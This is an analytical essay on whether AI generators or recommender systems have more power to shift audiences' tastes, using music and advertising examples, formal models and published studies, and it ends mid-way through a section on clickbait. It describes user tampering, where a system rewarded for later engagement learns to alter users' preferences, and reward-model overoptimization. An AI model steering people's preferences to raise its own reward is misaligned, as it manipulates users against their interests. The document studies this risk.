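# Generating versus recommending content as ways of steering preferences

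## How systems rewarded by audiences can change them

A recommender system, or recommender, selects or orders existing items for a user, such as songs, films, products or news stories. Its catalogue is the set of items it can choose from at a given time. A generator produces new text, images, sound or video, either as standalone pieces or in a dialogue. Companies use audience reactions to tune recommenders, and researchers have begun to do the same with generators. In both cases, the audience may change along with the system, because people might click, listen or buy more if their tastes were somewhat different. Researchers disagree about whether generators have much more power than recommenders to change tastes in this way.

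A music service could either rank songs that musicians have already released and play the top few, or compose a new song for each listener. Ranking is already in everyday use on a large scale, for example at Spotify, which offers over 100 million tracks. Composing for individual listeners exists mostly in research prototypes.

### From a reaction to the next output

A reaction is an immediate response to an item, such as a click, a skip, a purchase or a brain response. When a listener skips a song, the ranking version records the skip and adjusts a scoring function. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, write this function as f(u, i), the estimated match between user u and item i. At the next request, the service computes f for the candidate songs and returns the k with the highest scores. The listener's reactions therefore change which songs the service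 returns, but not the songs themselves.

When a system generates songs, listeners' reactions can change what it is able to compose. *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training* (Singh, Aryasomayajula and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a small scale. A listener supplied a song, and the model produced a new piece that resembled it. The listener rated the piece from 1 to 5 while the system logged listening time. After five users had rated the base model's output, the researchers retrained it on the 100 best-rated songs. They then opened the system to 50 users and retrained it on 100 songs that had outscored the closest example in the training set. The mean rating rose from 2.75 for the base model to 2.95 after the first retraining and 3.34 after the second. This was a pilot. The last figure rests on 174 songs, and a few of the ten source songs gave worse results after a round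 of retraining. The study also pooled everyone's ratings instead of fitting the model to one person.

Either loop may contain a response model, which is trained to predict how an audience will react to an item. Engineers often use its predictions as the reward when training the ranker or generator, because real listeners are few and respond slowly. A ranker applies the response model mostly to songs with some listening history. A generator can produce songs that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in the response model's training data or those with recorded audience reactions, and the model's predictions are less reliable for such songs.

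*Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the move from retrieving items to creating them. Wang and colleagues argued that ranking alone is inadequate because the catalogue may not hold what a person wants and clicks are a clumsy way to ask for it. They proposed GeneRec, which keeps the ranking loop and adds another between users and a generator. An "instructor" module uses the user's instructions and clicks to determine whether to generate anything. If so, an "editor" reworks an existing item or a "creator" makes one from scratch. The result can join the catalogue and compete in the ranking. It can also go straight to users who have clearly asked for generated material or have rejected human-made items many times.

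Wang and colleagues also list six checks for generated items: bias, privacy, safety, authenticity, legality and identifiability. Safety includes psychological harm, but none of the six covers a gradual change in the user's tastes. Such a change could raise clicks, viewing time and retention, which are among their suggested measures of success.

### The range from ranking to conversation

Most real systems fall between the two versions of the music service, on a range with five steps: ranking, choosing a thumbnail, rewriting an item, generating an item, and holding a conversation.

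A system can change an item's thumbnail without changing the item. Netflix has a fixed set of artwork for each title and shows each member the image with the highest predicted reward (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026, *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*). Google's system for billions of short videos is less personal. It takes a few candidate frames from each video, continually updates an estimate of how often each one attracts viewers across the whole audience, and shows a frame more often the more likely it is to be the best (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*). The system in *What Would You Click?* (2026) comes closer to rewriting because it edits the frame itself, heavily for viewers who like stylised pictures and lightly for those who prefer realism.

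Spotify and Universal Music Group announced in May 2026 that paying subscribers would be able to make AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists. A user might turn a folk song into a dance track, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. GeneRec's editor could make the same change based on past clicks, without the listener asking for it.

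Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the closest thing to the composing version of the music service, a prototype described in *PAG-Agent*. They collected ten favourite songs from each of 100 people, along with a profile that included age, occupation and cultural background. One model used eight of the songs and the profile to describe the person's taste, including styles to avoid. Another turned the description into instructions for a music generator. Fifty of the participants later rated albums on a five-point scale, without knowing that any were tailored. For personal preference, albums from a generic prompt scored 3.68, albums from a single prompt with the same personal information scored 4.12, and albums from the full method scored 4.76. Ratings of musicality barely differed (4.30, 4.42 and 4.40), so the gain seems to have come from matching each person's taste and not from better music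 in general.

A conversational system can recommend only existing songs and still generate new text about them. *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a study in which people used ChatGPT for music recommendations every day, with stages for analysing their preferences, presenting songs and collecting feedback. In *Recommendation with Generative Models*, Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024) describe systems that could talk with a user and then either create an item or recommend a close existing match. A conversation can therefore include any of the other steps, as well as reasons, praise and follow-up questions.

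Streaming services also receive generated songs. Hawkins (2026), in *Tidal Just Went Further Than Spotify Ever Has On AI-Generated Music*, reported that almost half of the music Tidal received over three months was entirely AI-made. Once such a song is in a catalogue, a recommender that plays it is still selecting content, even though the song was generated.

### "Generative recommendation" is usually selection

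The term "generative recommendation" can be misleading because it has two senses. Hou and colleagues apply it to any use of generative models in a recommender, from inventing training data to creating items. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes the narrower sense normally used in large production systems, where the model generates identifiers of catalogue items. Each item has a short code, called a semantic ID, and the model predicts the code of the next item much as a language model predicts the next word.

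*Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model at the music service of the Russian company Yandex. Each code has three parts, each with 32,000 possible values, which allows about 33 trillion codes for a catalogue of tens of millions of items. Only codes that match real tracks can produce a recommendation. The system looks up the matching tracks, scores them and passes the best to a final ranker. In a seven-day live test, the model replaced more than 15 older components, and total listening time did not change significantly (+0.25%). The model is a better-engineered ranker, but it cannot compose music. Other systems restrict their output to existing items during prediction itself. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes the usual method, a tree of valid codes that blocks any sequence that doesn't lead to an existing item.

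*Text2Playlist* (Delcluze, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the streaming service Deezer that "generates" playlists from a typed request, although all the tracks already exist. The useful test for any such system is whether it can output something that was not in the catalogue when the user arrived.

### Reactions, preference shifts and persuasion

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. A preference shift is then a change in what a person will like or choose later. It differs from a reaction, although each can lead to the other. A streaming service infers which artists a listener likes from what they play, but the playing can also come before the liking, because people often grow fond of what they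 have been doing.

Nearly all the figures that companies and laboratories publish measure people's reactions to content. The 4.76 for tailored albums shows that people liked the albums when they heard them, but not what they would choose a month later. Even a change in habits is ambiguous. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify (2026)* reports a 21-day experiment in which an added source of recommendations raised listening to unfamiliar podcast shows by 14.3%. Listeners may have become more adventurous, or they may always have been willing to try new shows and finally saw some good ones. To tell which, researchers would have to offer the same choices afterwards to people with and without the earlier exposure, and see whether their choices still differed.

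Not every shift in preferences is harmful. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and they give weight to what people want their own preferences to be. For example, a listener who asks a music service to help them learn to like jazz wants their preferences to change.

A record label that pays to promote a singer intends to persuade listeners, but a music service can shift their tastes without anyone intending it. If engineers reward the service for listening time, it tries many sequences of songs on many listeners, and training strengthens whichever sequences bring in more minutes, including any that do so by altering taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and to David Krueger and colleagues. Krueger's group pointed out that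 a system can gain an audience that earns it more reward either by attracting people who are easier to serve or by changing the people it has.

### Performative prediction and user tampering

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the thing predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform. If the model predicts that a visitor will like a video and the platform displays it prominently as a result, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, when drivers crowd onto a road that was forecast to be empty. A model whose predictions affect people can reach a low error in two ways. It can fit people as they currently are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can move them to where they are easier to predict, which they call steering. The two are hard to tell apart using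 the model's own data, because a model can reach a stable point at which it looks optimal on the data its deployment produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

User tampering means changing users' preferences or opinions because the change brings the system more reward later. Performative prediction doesn't require such a reward. To see how tampering could arise, suppose the music service's reward is minutes of listening over a 30-day month, and a new listener likes folk (the numbers are invented).

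1. The service tries several styles. The listener plays folk for 40 minutes a day and electronic study beats for 30.
2. It plays study beats anyway for ten days, at a cost of 100 minutes. The beats grow familiar, and the listener comes to like them as a background to everything.
3. For the remaining twenty days the listener leaves the beats on for 55 minutes a day.

The month comes to 1,400 minutes, compared with 1,200 if the service plays only folk. If the listener's taste could not change, beats would bring only 900 minutes, and a service trained to maximise monthly minutes would favour folk. Kasirzadeh and Evans's formal definition of tampering centres on this comparison between what the system learns to recommend and what it would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on preferences. A service rewarded only for each day's minutes would also favour folk. But if it played beats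 because of a bad forecast, and the listener then grew to like them, the forecast would have come true without any tampering.

The service in the example needs only a reward that counts later listening and enough trials to learn that the ten-day detour leads to more reward overall. It doesn't have to represent taste or plan in any rich sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans found a similar policy in a simulation of political news, where a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm recommended content that lost clicks early and gained them later.

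### Three questions and three views

The ranking version of the service needs suitable study beats in its catalogue, while the composing version could start from the listener's favourite folk songs and add a little more drum loop each day. Whether this difference matters depends on three questions. The first is whether the freedom to compose increases the reward for changing the listener's taste. The second is whether the system learns to do this in training, since a rewarding strategy does no harm if it is never learned, and a generator might learn it earlier or later than a ranker would. The third is how easily the change can be detected. A ranker's log lists songs that anyone can play, whereas a composer may give each listener music that nobody else has heard.

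Three competing views differ mainly on steering capacity, the largest preference shift a system could cause with the outputs available to it. The first holds that generation is far more powerful than recommendation, because a generator can make the song that would shift a listener's preferences most, even if no musician ever recorded it. The second holds that recommendation is nearly as powerful, because a catalogue of 100 million tracks already has something close to almost any song, and musicians will supply more of whatever the ranking rewards. The third holds that the audience limits both kinds of system. Listeners get bored, skip and cancel, and their tastes may move only so far whatever they hear. If so, it matters much less whether a system generates songs or recommends them.

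## The case that generation is the more powerful channel

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a post on X in June 2025, the month after Google announced its video generator Veo 3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes the post at length. Karpathy noted that platforms such as TikTok can only index, rank and serve a finite set of videos, which people make at some expense. Creators gradually learn what audiences like, and a ranking algorithm learns which video to show to whom, a combination Karpathy called "a very, very poor optimizer". Karpathy conceded that it works well enough that people are already addicted to TikTok, but argued that it comes nowhere near what is possible in principle.

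A generated video, by contrast, is the output of a neural network, and engineers can calculate how a small change to the network would change that output. They can therefore adjust the network step by step to raise any score they can measure. Karpathy's examples were engagement, pupil dilation and ad conversions. He expected this kind of optimization to be far stronger than the existing kind, and thought that revising the prompts alone might be enough.

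The post is a forecast, and the newsletter describes a more extreme scenario in which teenagers watch for 12 hours a day instead of two or three. Neither is backed by measurements, and both are about reactions. The argument also applies to any other score, but preference shifts are a harder target. A viewer's pupils respond within seconds, while a change in taste may take weeks to show, so an optimizer aiming at taste gets far fewer readings to learn from.

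Karpathy argues both that generators have more possible outputs than recommenders and that they can search those outputs better. A system could have either advantage without the other.

### More outputs to choose from

If a generator can output every item in a recommender's catalogue, as well as others, it has at least as much capacity to steer preferences as the recommender. It can output whichever catalogue item would shift a particular listener's preferences most, so the largest shift it can cause is at least as large as the recommender's. The same is true of sequences of items.

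Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to advertising in *NextAds*. They write that an advertiser would ideally choose, from all possible videos, the one with the highest utility for a given user, product and context. In practice it chooses from a small pool of finished videos, because filming is slow, expensive and dependent on professionals. They regard selection as an approximation forced on the industry by these constraints, and they expect cheap generation to make it unnecessary. They also expect faster learning, because a generator could revise an ad in response to viewers' reactions while the campaign is running, whereas at present those reactions can only influence the next round of production.

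The superset argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises:

- The generator can output every catalogue item, or something with the same effect. Few generators can. A music model can't produce the actual recording that a couple danced to at their wedding. The easy repair is to give the generator the catalogue as well, as in GeneRec and the conversational systems that Deldjoo and colleagues describe. The premise then holds automatically, but the comparison becomes one between a catalogue and a catalogue plus a generator.
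- An item's effect does not depend on where it came from. This fails if people care who made a song, or whether their friends know it.
- The system can find the item that works. Steering capacity is about what a system *could* cause, so the argument doesn't strictly need this premise, but any real effect on listeners does.
- Making the item takes little enough time and money.

Even with all four premises, the conclusion is only "at least as much". The extra steering capacity could be zero.

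The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has tried something quite close to Karpathy's idea at scale. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes an advertising system on the platform, which has over 400 million daily users. A model predicts semantic IDs for what a user will want next, with separate codes for a video's content and its creative style. The system can turn these codes into shot-by-shot instructions, which software agents use to make a new video with sound and effects, instead of looking up an existing one. Kuaishou trains the system by reinforcement learning, mainly to improve user feedback, while requiring minimum standards for video quality and for the match with the user's interests. The feedback consists of clicks, likes and purchases, supplemented by predictions from the platform's ranking models.

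Ad revenue rose by 1.87% compared with a strong system that selected from existing videos. Cheng and colleagues credit the whole gain to generation, but their intermediate result suggests that about half of it came from the new codes. These raised revenue by 0.90% when the system still selected from the fixed pool, which leaves about 0.96% for generation and the training that went with it. That gain is valuable to an advertising business, but small compared with Karpathy's prediction.

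The test may understate what generation can do, because the system is too slow to make a video while the user waits. Predicting someone's interests takes about a tenth of a second, but making a video takes about 180 seconds. Kuaishou therefore makes videos in advance and stores them by code. When no stored video matches, Kuaishou shows the user the nearest one and queues the missing one to be made. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, in which a platform generates an ad only when the expected gain over the best existing one exceeds the cost.

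### How much more: a numerical model

The superset argument gives no sense of how large the advantage is. A simple model can, at the price of some strong assumptions.

Suppose each song has d numerical features, such as tempo, brightness or how nasal the singing is. Each feature independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a song is a standard normal vector in d dimensions. A listener's reaction is a weighted sum of the features, using the listener's own weights. The squares of the weights sum to 1, so the reaction is the song's projection on one direction. Reactions to random songs therefore also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however many features there are.

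A recommender with access to the weights plays the highest-scoring song in its catalogue. On average, the best of N random songs scores a little under √(2 ln N). For a billion songs, the formula gives 6.4 and the actual average is about 6. Catalogue size makes little difference, since the best of 100 million songs, roughly Spotify's catalogue, would still score about 5.7.

Without a limit, a generator could raise its score indefinitely by exaggerating the right features. No real listener's enjoyment keeps rising as the tempo goes to infinity, so the model needs a limit. A natural one is the length of a typical song's feature vector, which is √d because the square of each feature averages 1. The best song of that length points exactly in the listener's preferred direction and scores √d.

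| Number of features (d) | Generator's best score | Best of a billion songs | Random songs needed to match the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | about 6 | about 1,300 |
| 36 | 6 | about 6 | about 1 billion |
| 100 | 10 | about 6 | about 10²³ |

If there are 100 features, a recommender would need more than a quadrillion catalogues the size of Spotify's to match a generator, but it easily outperforms the generator if there are only 10.

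The 10-feature result doesn't refute the superset argument, because it breaks the premise that the generator can produce every song in the catalogue. The best catalogue song has a length of nearly 7, more than twice the typical 3.2. A billion random songs include a few such outliers, and the length limit stops the generator from copying them. If the generator could also play catalogue songs, the two systems would tie.

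To see why the number of features matters so much, suppose a listener cares equally about 100 features, so that each has a weight of 0.1. If the generator moves every feature one standard deviation in the direction the listener likes, each contributes 0.1 and the total is 10. No single feature is unusual, since about one random song in six goes at least that far on any given feature, but a random song effectively never does so on all 100. Even in the best of a billion random songs, the features average only about 0.6 standard deviations in the direction the listener likes.

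Only the features that affect the listener's reaction count, and there may be far fewer of these than it takes to describe a song. Suppose the generator can move each feature by at most one standard deviation. Its best score is then the sum of the weights, ignoring signs. If only ten of the 100 features matter to the listener, and they matter equally, that sum is 3.2. Uneven weights lower it further. If each feature accounts for half as much of the variation in reactions as the one before, the generator can't score above 2.4 even with infinitely many features. So the case for generation holds only if taste depends on several dozen features of roughly similar importance. If taste depends on a handful of strong features, a big catalogue already has songs with extreme values of all of them.

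Research on personalised language models offers some support for the model's basic form, though it concerns written replies, not music. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats a person's preferences as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the system learns only the weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a similar method called LoRe. A language model turns each reply into a vector (a long list of numbers), and training finds K directions in the vector space. Each user gets K weights for how much they care about each direction. The weighted directions add up to a single direction for each user, like the listener's in the song model.

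K is the number of ways users differ from one another, not the number of features that move them. Each of the K directions can draw on every number in the list, so people could differ in only five ways and still all respond to hundreds of features. A small K makes a new user's direction easy to learn, but that helps recommenders as much as generators.

### Selection pressure

Another way to compare the two systems is by how far each moves its output from a default, such as playing songs at random. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of an output's probability under the new system to its probability under the default. It is measured in nats, and zero means no change.

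Playing the best of n random songs has a KL divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n from playing one random song. To derive this, let u be a song's percentile among all songs, expressed from 0 to 1. For a random song, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n, the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, ln n + (n−1)·ln u, over songs chosen as the best of n. Among those songs, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

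OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this quantity as the amount of optimization a system has applied, and it grows very slowly with n. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. Choosing from a billion songs gives 19.7 nats, and a second billion would add only 0.7. A recommender would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ songs to double the 19.7 nats.

For real catalogues, the formula gives an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the true divergence can be lower, using the example of a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples the system takes, its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the divergence of always giving the better output. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely comes up twice. A catalogue with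 a billion tracks but only a thousand distinct kinds of song would provide much less pressure than its size suggests.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average reward by more than √(2σ² × KL). In the song model, where σ is 1, a KL of 19.7 nats allows a gain of at most 6.3. The recommender comes close to this limit, with a gain of about 6.1. A generator that shifts all its output by m units in the listener's preferred direction gains exactly m, with a KL of m²/2 nats, so a gain of 10 requires 50 nats. At the same KL, the generator is barely better than the recommender. Its advantage in the model is that it can go beyond 19.7 nats, the most the recommender can reach with its catalogue.

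Mroueh notes that fatter tails, where extreme rewards are more common, raise the limit. If reactions to songs followed an exponential distribution rather than a bell curve, the best of a billion would be about 20 standard deviations above average instead of 6. A few extraordinarily effective songs would therefore help recommenders.

A generator also may not use its extra nats effectively. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning moves a model much further in KL than best-of-n sampling does, and OpenAI found that best-of-n gains more per nat at small budgets. A large divergence can just mean that training has changed many things that don't affect the audience.

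Another problem is that the optimizer works from a model of the audience's responses, not from the audience. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and a second model trained on its judgments. As optimization against the second model increased, the gold-standard score rose and then fell. In OpenAI's own work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective got worse. That limit is only half of what a billion-song catalogue offers, although OpenAI hoped that better reward models would raise it considerably.

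### What the generator has to know

The song model assumed that both systems have the listener's exact weights. If they instead have to estimate the weights from the listener's reactions to 200 random songs, and half the variation in those reactions is noise, a standard regression with 100 features gets the direction of the weights roughly right. The generator then scores about 7 instead of 10, and the recommender about 4.3 instead of 6. Both lose the same fraction of their score, and the generator still outscores a recommender that has the exact weights.

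This works because every reaction to one song carries information about all the others. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a setting where one response's reward gives no information about another's. Each possible response's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the system learns about rewards only through M comparisons between pairs of responses. Whatever method it uses, its average gain is at most σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL divergence it may use and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given request.

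Data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the system has no information about the rest, so any untested response can only be expected to be average. Even with a trillion comparisons and p equal to 1, the gain can't exceed 7.5 standard deviations, however many nats are available to the system. In this setting, a generator gains nothing from inventing a new song until somebody has compared it with another.

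Whether generation is powerful therefore depends heavily on how well reactions carry over from old items to new ones. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula on written replies. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for human judges. The smaller models then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The largest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicted. This seems to weaken Karpathy's argument, because huge increases in data bring only modest gains.

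But the experiment doesn't quite test that argument. Karpathy was talking about changing the network so that it produces things it would otherwise hardly ever produce, whereas both of the experiment's optimization methods selected or reweighted replies that an unchanged language model had already written. Choosing the best of 8,192 replies applies about 8 nats. Aouad and colleagues list training that changes the network, and tests with real people, as future work.

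Their result does refute one simple version of the argument, in which generators win because they can make infinitely many videos. A generator that produces videos at random and keeps the best is a recommender that builds its catalogue slowly. At Kuaishou's 180 seconds each, making a billion videos one after another would take about 5,700 years. The advantage has to come from directed search, in which the system uses each result to choose what to change next. Two examples are gradient training through a response model and repeatedly revising a prompt.

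### Several requirements at once

One advantage of generation is that it can meet unusual combinations of requirements. The music service described earlier gains listening time if a folk listener comes to like study beats. Suppose the ideal song for winning this listener over would sound like their favourite folk singer, have a drum loop at the exact tempo they like to work to, and be about the town where they live. If each property occurs independently in one song in 10,000, all three occur together in one song in a trillion, so a catalogue of a billion songs has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing such a song.

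A generator can aim for all three properties from the start. Each extra requirement makes a match in the catalogue 10,000 times rarer, but may only add a line to the generator's prompt. Listeners also want different properties, so a lucky match for one is little help in finding one for the next.

How much this matters depends on how well a partial match works. The same catalogue contains about 100,000 songs with each property and about ten with each pair, so roughly 30 songs have two of the three. If each property adds a similar amount to the effect, the recommender can get about two-thirds of the full effect from one of those songs. The generator has a decisive advantage only when the properties have much more effect together than they add separately. For example, a song about the listener's town may have no effect if it's in a style they can't stand.

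Assuming that the three properties are independent also favours the case for generation. Songs about a particular town may well be folk songs, and musicians combine features on purpose. If one in ten of the songs with two of the properties also had the third, the billion-song catalogue would contain about one suitable song instead of 0.001.

Generators don't meet every requirement perfectly either. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o plan ads and Sora 2 produce them, for 250 user-product pairs in each of two tasks. Both models are now more than a year old. In the harder task, an ad had to suit the viewer, represent the product faithfully and fit into a video the viewer was watching. Compared with generated ads that ignored both the viewer and the video, the tailored ads scored much higher for personal content (8.32 against 2.24 out of 10) and fit with the video (8.67 against 3.89). But they scored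 lower for faithfulness to the product (7.89 against 9.58) and much lower for variety among the ads made for the same user (2.80 against 9.64).

These scores came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the comparison did not include ads selected from an existing pool, but they give a rough idea of how much can be lost by aiming at several things at once. Among the failures, an Adidas ad for someone interested in Nike could end up with shapes resembling the Nike swoosh, and one ad put an industrial-looking razor in a soft pastel setting because the viewer liked pastels. Xu and colleagues recommend falling back on a less personal ad when the user and the product don't suit each other.

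### Planned sequences and replies

A lasting change in taste will usually take more than one item, so the comparison has to cover sequences too. A recommender with a million songs can build 10⁶⁰ different sequences of ten, but it may lack the right song for a particular place in a sequence.

Suppose that moving the folk listener to study beats takes 20 steps, each with a song slightly closer to study beats than the previous one but similar enough to be comfortable. If the catalogue has a suitable song for any given step with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, the chance of completing the path is 12%. At 0.99 it is 82%. A generator can make the missing songs. The calculation somewhat understates the recommender's chances, because it could take a detour around a gap or accept a slightly larger jump. Still, small gaps in a catalogue can add up when a plan depends on every step.

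In advertising, Xu and colleagues describe "progressive storytelling", in which each ad builds on those the same person has already seen. In their demonstration for an espresso machine, the opening scenes show someone rushing out on a weekday and waiting for coffee. Later scenes show a cosy coffee routine at home, then weekend brunches, and finally the product details with a stronger push to buy. The system records what each viewer has seen and how they reacted. If a viewer swipes away early, the next ad gets to the point faster.

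The early ads in this plan are meant to make the viewer feel a need that the later ones can satisfy, not just to get a reaction. An advertising agency could film the same series, and a recommender could show it in order. The generator's extra power would come from writing a different series for each viewer and rewriting the remaining ads after every response. Xu and colleagues made the example to show that such a series is feasible, and did not test whether it sells espresso machines or changes what anyone wants. They warn that a system that learns what works on each person could unduly influence people's decisions.

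In a conversation the other person can object, and a reply works much better if it answers the objection. Someone who turns down a jazz album because jazz sounds chaotic needs a different answer from someone who finds it pretentious. Deldjoo and colleagues describe systems in which users criticise a recommendation and the system adjusts immediately. They also expect language models to make recommendations more engaging through persuasive dialogue that adapts to context. The same exchange could help users find music they already like or talk them into liking something else.

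If the best reply depends on the whole conversation, a company couldn't write enough good replies in advance. With 20 possible objections at each turn, there are 3.2 million possible five-turn conversations, even before anyone mentions their own circumstances. A language model can write each reply as it is needed. But if the best answer to an objection is the same whatever came before it, a recommender could pick from 20 stock answers. The advantage of generation therefore grows with how much the best reply depends on what the person has already said.

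## The case that selection from a responsive catalogue is nearly as powerful

The song model in the previous section used a fixed catalogue of random songs. Real catalogues grow every day, and the people who add to them pay attention to what audiences play. If a recommender's rankings can lead musicians to record the songs needed to steer listeners' preferences, the recommender has some of a generator's power without composing anything.

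Streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025, after adding about 106,000 a day that year, according to data from Luminate in Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). Video grows much faster, with YouTube reporting on its 20th birthday in 2025 that people upload over 20 million videos a day on average.

A larger catalogue does little by itself to strengthen the case for selection. In the song model, a year of uploads raises the score of a listener's best song by only about 0.03 standard deviations, because the new songs are as random as the old ones. Nearly half of the 253 million tracks had fewer than ten plays in 2025. The case therefore depends on creators (the musicians, video makers and writers who supply a catalogue) aiming their new work at whatever the ranking rewards.

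### Whether creators follow the ranking

Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of major US newspapers and found the online ones more ideologically slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its ranking algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved towards that of the print ones. This is good evidence that producers adjust what they make and can do so quickly, although a headline is far easier to rewrite than an album. Musicians seem to respond too. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, cite reporting that artists changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules.

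A ranking can also change how much content people make. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran an eight-day experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. For one group of users, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators. Those users watched 1.34% less than a control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos, perhaps because seeing fewer popular creators made competing seem less daunting. The experiment doesn't show whether they made a different kind of video, which matters more for steering. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models a similar trade-off, in which how much a ranking explores affects both users' short-term satisfaction and how often creators produce.

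### A model of creators competing for listeners

Jagadeesan and colleagues built a simple model of how a ranking shapes what creators make. Applied to music, it works like this:

1. Each listener has a taste vector, which works like the listener's weights in the song model.
2. Each of P musicians releases one song, which is also a vector. Its length is the song's quality, and its direction is the genre. A song of quality q costs q^β to make, where β is at least 1. A higher β means that costs climb more steeply.
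3. The platform plays each listener the song with the highest weighted sum of features for them. It breaks ties at random.
4. A musician earns 1 for each listener who hears the song, minus the cost of making it.

In the model's equilibrium, no musician could do better by changing strategy alone. Musicians have to randomise, because if they all released equally good songs, any one of them could make a slightly better song and take every listener.

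With a single listener, let F(q) be the equilibrium probability that a given musician's song is worse than q. A song of quality q wins if all P−1 rival songs are worse, which has probability F(q)^(P−1). Competition drives profit to zero, so this probability must equal the cost, q^β. Therefore F(q) = q^(β/(P−1)), for q between 0 and 1. Nobody makes a song with quality above 1, because it would cost more than the listener is worth.

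If β is 2, the song the listener hears has an average quality of 0.80 with two musicians, 0.69 with ten, and 0.67 with a huge number. Extra musicians lower the average slightly because each has less chance of winning and so spends less.

If N listeners share the same taste, musicians compete for a prize of N instead of 1, and the highest quality they will produce rises to N^(1/β). With β at 2, songs made for a million like-minded listeners can be 1,000 times as good as songs made for one. A ranking in this model can therefore lead musicians to make excellent songs for a crowd, but only poor ones for an individual.

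The ranking rule also affects quality. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) considers a rule that picks at random from all the items except the worst. With ten musicians, one listener and β = 2, switching to this rule would cut the average quality the listener hears from 0.69 to about 0.32, because coming first would earn a musician no more than coming ninth.

### Specialisation

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when listeners fall into two equally large groups, the genres musicians make depend on the angle θ between the groups' taste vectors and on β, which measures how steeply musicians' costs climb. If β is at most 2/(1 − cos θ), there is an equilibrium in which every musician makes the same compromise genre. Above that threshold, musicians always spread over several genres. The threshold is 2 for groups with nothing in common, 4 for groups 60° apart and about 15 for groups 30°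 apart. So when the groups have similar tastes, musicians can all settle on a single genre unless costs climb extremely steeply.

Listeners may lose little from a compromise. If the groups are 60° apart, a song halfway between them is 30° from each. Its value to either group is cos 30°, or 87%, of the value of an equally good song aimed at that group. Even if the groups have nothing in common (90° apart), the figure is 71%.

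A responsive catalogue is a serious problem for the claim that generation is far more powerful. With 100 features in the song model, a song made for a taste 30° away from a listener's would score 8.7, compared with 10 for the generator's best song and about 6 for the best of a billion random songs. Most of the generator's lead came from assuming that nobody made the catalogue's songs to suit particular tastes.

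But there must be enough groups to put every listener within 30° of a song. Suppose tastes vary in K independent ways and are equally likely to point in any direction, so that some people dislike what others like. Covering every listener then takes at least 78 songs if K is 5, which any catalogue could supply, but more than 10³¹ if K is 100. A responsive catalogue can therefore come close to a generator if people's tastes cluster or differ in only a few ways, but not if they vary independently in a hundred ways.

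### Clickbait

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) distinguish work that users value from tricks that only hold their attention. In their example of a social network, a post with quality q and sensationalism s gets engagement of q + s, but sensationalism takes less effort to produce than quality. A user's benefit from the post is q − s/t + α, where t is their tolerance for sensationalism and α is their benefit from a post with q and s both zero. The platform shows the most engaging post among those with a benefit of at least zero, since the user would ignore any others.

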